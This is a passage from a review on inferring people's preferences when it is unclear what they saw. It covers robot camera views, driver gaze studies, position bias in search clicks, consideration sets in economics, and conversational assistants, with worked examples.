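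The researchers recorded every demonstration with several cameras, then trained networks on different combinations of the views. In three tasks with objects inside bags, on shelves or around a table, the head camera alone outperformed fixed chest and wrist cameras by an average of 45 percentage points. Adding the wrist cameras to the head camera lowered success by about 18 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the head camera already provided everything needed, since the operator had done the task with only that view, and that the extra views were mostly a distraction.

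The head camera had two advantages that the comparison does not separate. It showed what the operator saw, and it had a clearer view because the shelves often blocked the other cameras. A fairer test of whether sharing the operator's view helps would compare the head camera with an equally clear camera that the operator had not used.

A robot that shares the operator's view still lacks the operator's memory. An operator searching for a lime remembers which places they have already checked, while the network acts on the current image and arm positions. The right movement for the same image may therefore differ, depending on what the operator saw a few seconds earlier.

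### Changing what a person sees

Another option is to improve the person's view instead of the robot's. The researchers who inferred players' mistaken ideas about a game's physics took this approach in a later project. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, built an assistant that alters what a person sees so that the person ends up with accurate beliefs. From the images or messages it could show, it picks the one that minimises

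KL(the assistant's belief ‖ the belief it predicts the person will form)

Hong and colleagues used the same measure of difference for choice rules. To predict the person's belief, the assistant needs a model of how they interpret what they see. As in the earlier project, it learns this model from tasks where it knows the person's goal.

In one task, players had to keep a falling spacecraft level, and they tended to underestimate its tilt. For example, if a player reads a tilt of 10 degrees as 5, the assistant can set the on-screen indicator to 20 so the player reads it as 10. The assistant fitted a curve to each player's actions and learned to exaggerate the tilt by different amounts for different people. The 12 players kept the craft significantly more level with its help. They had all played without help first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

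In another task, the same 12 people had to find their way across a grid without seeing where they were. At each step, an assistant named one object in front of them, but their maps left out some of the objects. When the assistant assumed the maps were complete, it often named objects people could not find on them. After it learned from people's movements which objects were missing, it named ones they could use, and they reached their goals faster.

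Reddy and colleagues deliberately avoid inferring what the person wants, and they checked the accuracy of beliefs only with simulated people. But the same change should make goals easier to infer. A player who lets the craft tilt may seem not to care about landing safely. If the player corrects the tilt as soon as the indicator exaggerates it, an observer can tell that the player does care. This method still needs a model of the person's perception, which a shared camera does not.

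### What a driver has noticed

A car can record where its driver looks, though it cannot limit the driver to the view from its own cameras. The survey *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes the usual method. A system estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, finds the objects in the road scene, and checks which ones the gaze falls on.

*TransGaze-Object* (2026) uses 373,488 pairs of images from 35 people driving on real roads, labelled with the object each driver was looking at. In the simulator test in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026), the screen highlights the object to look at, so the correct answer is known. But people can look at something without noticing it, and they notice many things they aren't looking at directly.

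To measure what drivers notice, researchers have to ask them. Zhu, Misu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism*, paused a driving video, removed the vehicles and pedestrians, and asked 44 people where these had been. Biswas, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, asked 20 people in a virtual-reality simulator to press a button on the steering wheel whenever they noticed a vehicle, pedestrian or two-wheeler.

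The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether a driver had noticed an object.

| Method | Paused video | Button presses |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the driver noticed nothing | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| Assume the driver noticed whatever they looked at | 54.9% | 46.9% |
| Combine gaze with object properties and a limit on memory | 72.4% | 65.5% |
| Neural network that uses gaze and the positions of all the objects | Not tested | 72.3% |

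The simple gaze rule did worse in both studies than assuming drivers had noticed nothing. In the paused-video study, adding properties of the objects, such as whether they stood out or crossed the car's path, raised accuracy from 62.0% to 69.9%. Adding peripheral vision and memory raised it to 72.4%. Much of the improvement therefore came from knowing which objects people tend to notice, which is only weak evidence of what one particular driver saw.

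The labels have weaknesses too. In the paused video, someone may have noticed a pedestrian but forgotten where the pedestrian was. In the simulator, an object counted as noticed after the button press, even if the driver later lost track of it.

Both groups wanted to avoid unnecessary warnings, not to infer preferences, but a car that learns how cautiously its owner likes to drive would need the same information. Suppose a driver does not slow down for a cyclist. A cautious driver slows for a cyclist they have noticed with probability 0.9, and a hasty one with probability 0.1. Neither slows for a cyclist they have not noticed. If the car starts with even odds and assumes that the driver saw the cyclist, it will put the probability that the driver is hasty at 0.9. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the driver saw the cyclist, the figure is

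(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.93 / 1.30, or about 0.72

If the car warned the driver in time and the driver still did not slow down, the car could return to 0.9 without estimating anything from gaze.

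## Clicks and purchases by people who did not see every option

Search engines and online shops record the choices of millions of people, while a car that tries to learn how cautious its owner is can observe only one driver. The websites' developers still have the same difficulty as the car's, because their records show what each person clicked or bought but rarely which options they looked at before choosing. Engineers and economists have long worked on this problem, mostly with data on real people's choices.

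### Where people look on a page of results

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of 29 students who used Google to answer ten questions. The students tended to read from the top down. Before clicking on the first result, they had looked at the second 57% of the time, the third 30% and the sixth only 4%. Usually only the first five or six results fitted on the screen. If someone doesn't click on a result near the bottom, they probably haven't seen it, so we can infer as little about their preferences from the missing click as from the choice of object A when a screen hid object B.

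Position also seemed to affect how people treated results they had seen. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. This could have been because the first was usually better, so the researchers had judges rate the results and secretly swapped the top two for some students in a second group. On 17 of the swapped pages, the judges rated the second result more relevant and the student clicked on just one of the two. In 10 of those cases, it was the first. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people trust the search engine's order.

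One simple rule avoids much of this difficulty. If someone clicks on the third result but not the second, they probably saw the second and passed over it, so the rule infers that they prefer the third. These inferences agreed with the judges 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. The rule needs only a rough idea of what people have seen. But it can only find preferences for a lower result over a higher one, and a program that learns only from these preferences tends to reverse the ranking.

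### Separating what people saw from what they liked

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, use a different approach, based on what search researchers call the examination model. In its simplest form, people click on a result if they see it and find it relevant:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(found relevant)

The first probability depends only on the result's position, and the second depends only on the result and the person searching. Suppose a site always lists recipe A first and recipe B fifth.

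| | Recipe A, in first place | Recipe B, in fifth place |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who click on it | 18% | 8% |
| Visitors who see it | 90% | 25% |
| Clicks among visitors who see it | 18 / 90 = 20% | 8 / 25 = 32% |

A gets more than twice as many clicks as B, but people who see both kinds of listing are more likely to want B. A program that learned from the raw clicks would leave A at the top, where it would keep getting clicks.

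The model leaves out trust in the ranking, which may matter less for purchases than for clicks. *The Power of Rankings* used data from an experiment that varied the order in which a travel or shopping site listed products. A product's position affected what people looked at but in many cases had no further effect on what they bought, according to *Do we really buy those 'Top-Rated' deals when we shop online?* (2018), a summary by the paper's publisher, INFORMS.

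### Moving results to measure exposure

A developer can estimate how often people see each position, without tracking their eyes, by sometimes swapping the first result with one lower down before showing the page. Suppose 18% of visitors click recipe A when it is in first place and 5% click it when it is in fifth. The recipe is the same, so the difference must come from the position. People therefore see fifth place 5/18, or 28%, as often as first. This ratio doesn't show how often people see either place, but it is enough to rank the recipes.

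The developer then weights each click by 1 / P(seen), a method called inverse propensity weighting. In 1,000 visits, B gets 80 clicks that count four times each, which makes 320. A gets 180 clicks that count about 1.1 times each, which makes 200. These are the clicks each recipe would have got if every visitor had seen it. The method uses only the clicks, so the developer doesn't have to work out whether a particular person saw a result and rejected it or missed it.

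Weighting clicks to correct for how often people saw each result cannot help with results that nobody sees. It is also unreliable for results that people rarely see, because a few accidental clicks then get very large weights. Developers often cap the weights for this reason. In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating how often people saw the low positions did little harm, while underestimating it could make the ranking worse. They also found that a program trained on uncorrected clicks stopped improving with more data, whereas one trained on corrected clicks approached the performance of a program trained on complete ratings.

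### Tests with real users

The same researchers tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. They swapped results for seven days to estimate exposure, and trained two programs on 21 days of clicks, one with the correction and one without. They then mixed results from two rankings on each page and recorded which ranking got more clicks. The corrected program won 95 searches against the uncorrected one, lost 60 and tied 102. Against the site's hand-tuned ranking, it won 87, lost 48 and tied 83. This is good evidence that correcting for the average exposure rate at each position can improve a ranking, though it comes from one small search engine.

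*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) tested the standard corrections on a large dataset from Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and found no clear improvement in ranking. When experts judged the results, every program trained on clicks did worse than BM25, an old formula based on matching words. The experts had to guess what people meant by each search, so their ratings may differ from what the people searching wanted. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that the corrections work everywhere.

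Swapping results also gives some visitors a worse page. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, tried to avoid this at Viator, a site that sells tours. They had GPT-4o-mini score how well each tour matched a search, then compared clicks on tours with the same score in different positions. The site shows tours in a grid, and they estimated that in the second row, people were about 10% more likely to look at the fourth tour than the third, perhaps because it was at the edge of the screen. A simple top-to-bottom rule would miss this pattern.

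A new ranking that used these estimates matched the existing one on the standard measure and did about 2% better on a measure that gives more weight to bookings from low positions. Petrov and colleagues had not yet tested the new ranking on live visitors. The method also assumes that the language model's score captures all the information about a tour's relevance that the site's own ranking uses. If it doesn't, tours near the top will be more relevant than their scores indicate, and the estimated effect of position will be too large.

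### Exposure in recommender systems

A recommender system shows each person only a few items from a catalogue that may contain millions, so most people never have a chance to click on most items. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes how this can create a feedback loop. Items that the system shows more often get more clicks, and the next version of the system learns to show them even more. The paper also points out that an item's clicks depend on what appears beside it. A decent film will get fewer clicks next to two favourites than next to two films nobody wants, even if everyone sees all three.

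The records often do not list what each person was shown. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) therefore trains a program to estimate which items a person was likely to encounter at a given time. Its examples of encountered items are the ones the person chose, along with similar and popular items from the same moment. It then weights the choices by these estimates. A popular item that the person never encountered would be a misleading example, so the correction depends on how well the examples match what the person encountered.

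The largest gains in live tests come from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. *USD* (2025) reports that a new system raised a measure of click-through by 35.4% and 14.5% in a week-long test on two parts of the site's homepage. The system corrected for bias in exposure and clicks, but it also selected its training data by what users seemed to intend, so the test does not show how much the corrections contributed. People might also have clicked more because the pictures were more tempting, without liking what they found any more than before.

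### Buyers who know about only some products

Economists have the same problem with purchases. They use the term "consideration set" for the products a buyer actually considers. In a model with consideration sets, the probability of buying a product is the average of the probabilities of buying it from each possible set, weighted by how likely each set is.

Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, applied such a model to home computer sales from 1996 to 1998. The data covered 723 different computers, far more than any buyer could know about. She estimated awareness from companies' advertising and a survey of what people read and watched. The typical mark-up, meaning the share of the price above production cost, was 15% when allowing for limited awareness, compared with 5% in a model that assumed everyone knew every computer.

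The two models also gave different estimates of how buyers respond to prices. For one of Compaq's Presario computers, a 1% price rise reduced sales by 3.5% in the model with limited awareness and by 29.5% in the other. A small price rise should send buyers elsewhere if they know about hundreds of nearly identical machines, but many will pay more if they know about only a few. Goeree had no direct record of which computers buyers had heard of, so these figures depend on how well advertising predicts awareness.

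In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) ran an experiment in which they knew which options each person had been shown. They offered 149 Yale students ten goods from the university bookshop, which normally cost about $20 to $25 each, at random discounts. Each student made 50 choices, and each time the screen showed only some of the goods. The researchers made a good more likely to appear when its price was higher, as a shop might display its most profitable products prominently.

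| How the researchers analysed the choices | Effect of an extra dollar on the odds of choosing a good | Odds of choosing product 1 over product 10 at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming students saw all ten goods | 5% lower | 0.24 |
| Using the goods each student saw | 16% lower | 1.4 |
| Inferring from the choices what students saw | 15–18% lower | 1.8–4.3 |

Assuming that students saw every product made them look much less sensitive to price, because expensive products sold well partly by appearing more often. Students also slightly preferred product 1 to product 10, but the assumption made them seem to prefer product 10, because product 1 rarely appeared.

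The method in the last row infers how attention responds to price from the size of an asymmetry in how buyers switch between products. If people consider every product, then under the usual assumptions, raising A's price by a dollar moves as many buyers to B as raising B's price by a dollar moves to A. The two numbers can differ when a price also affects whether people notice a product. The method recovered the price effect well, but its estimates for rarely shown products were imprecise.

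In these two studies, ignoring limited awareness made computer buyers look more sensitive to price than they were, and students less sensitive. People can also notice a product but misjudge its price. *Bounded Attention and Attenuated Elasticities* (2026) models buyers who notice only part of each price change. If they would cut their purchases by 4% for every 1% rise they noticed, but notice only half of each rise, their purchases will fall by only 2% for every 1% rise in the actual price. Because ignoring inattention can make people look either too sensitive to price or not sensitive enough, an economist cannot correct for it by adjusting every estimate the same way.

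### When economists can ignore what buyers considered

Allowing for inattention sometimes makes little difference to estimates of how a product's price affects its own sales. In one comparison of 20 products, *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026) found that a 1% price rise cut a product's own sales by an average of 1.48% in a model with inattention and 1.53% in an ordinary one. The models differed much more on how a price rise affects sales of other products. With inattention, about 98% of the estimates implied that raising one product's price would also reduce sales of another, whereas the ordinary model implies that the other product's sales would rise.

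Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove that we can work out how much money people would need to be as well off after a price change as before it without knowing their consideration sets. Their examples include the 20% tax that Britain put on private school fees in January 2025.

Suppose the tax adds £3,000 to a school's fees, and the only alternative is a free state school. The families for whom £1,000 would be enough compensation are exactly those who would choose the state school if the fees had stayed the same and they were offered £1,000 to choose it. A family that has never considered the state school would not take the offer, and it would indeed need the full £3,000. So an economist who can predict how many families would accept the offer does not need to know which ones had considered both schools.

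This calculation works only if the tax does not change which schools families consider. If people stop considering options as prices rise, it gives only an upper limit on the share for whom a payment is enough. It also does not reveal preferences, because the economist cannot tell whether families who stay at the private school love it or know little about the alternative.

Why people keep an option matters when a policy changes what they consider or are given. In Medicare Part D, the US programme that covers prescription drugs for older people, over 90% of returning members keep the same plan each year. Moving them to a cheaper plan will annoy them if they stayed because changing would be a nuisance, but it may help them if they stayed because they had not looked at other plans. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that much of the inertia is due to inattention. In their model, moving everyone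 to a cheaper plan has almost no benefit on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 has a large benefit.

### From average exposure to one person

The corrections for search use averages. If 25% of visitors see the fifth recipe, a developer can estimate how many visitors want it without knowing which ones saw it. But the estimate can be wrong, even for a large group, if the people who see low results have different tastes from those who don't. Suppose half of all visitors read the whole page and half never scroll down to the fifth recipe. If 40% of the first half want it and none of the second half do, 20% of visitors will click it. Dividing by the average exposure of 50% gives 40%, twice the true figure. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) cites evidence that models predict clicks better when they account for each user's viewing habits.

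The average is even less useful for a single person. Suppose people who like recipe B click on it 80% of the time when they see it, and people who don't like it click 10% of the time. Before seeing what a visitor does, an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the visitor likes B. The visitor does not click.

| What the observer knows | Probability that the visitor likes B |
|---|---|
| The visitor saw B | 0.18 |
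| The visitor did not see B | 0.50 |
| 25% of all visitors see B | 0.45 |

The last figure is right on average, but it is too high for every visitor who saw the recipe and too low for every visitor who didn't. The error grows if the observer treats repeated visits as separate evidence. After 20 visits without a click, the probability that the visitor likes B falls to 0.02, but it should still be 0.50 if the visitor never scrolls down.

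### Assistants that infer preferences from conversation

AI assistants that make recommendations have to judge one person at a time, and many researchers now train and test them on inferring preferences the person has not stated. In *PB-GRPO* (2026), an assistant talks for up to eight rounds with a language model that plays a user with a hidden preference, which the assistant has to infer from the user's tone, reactions and choice of topics.

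*Where and What* (2026) uses inverse planning to infer what a user likes. For each item in a scene, a model estimates how likely the user's latest remark would be if they liked the item and if they disliked it. For example, if the user asks "Any other options?", they probably dislike the jacket on show. But the question is weaker evidence of dislike if they may have overlooked the jacket.

Preferences inferred from earlier conversations can also mislead an assistant. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) has models decide whether to apply such a preference or suppress it as unsuited to the current request. Someone who booked cheap hotels on their last trip may want to save money, or may have seen a list with nothing better on it. In the second case, the assistant should not apply a preference for cheap hotels at all.

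An assistant can ask users what they prefer instead of relying only on their clicks. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) tests whether travel assistants can draw out preferences that the user knows but has not mentioned. Asking what someone likes would not be enough if they have never heard of the best hotel for them. The assistant would have to describe the hotel before asking about it, much as a website can move a result to the top of the page so that users see it.
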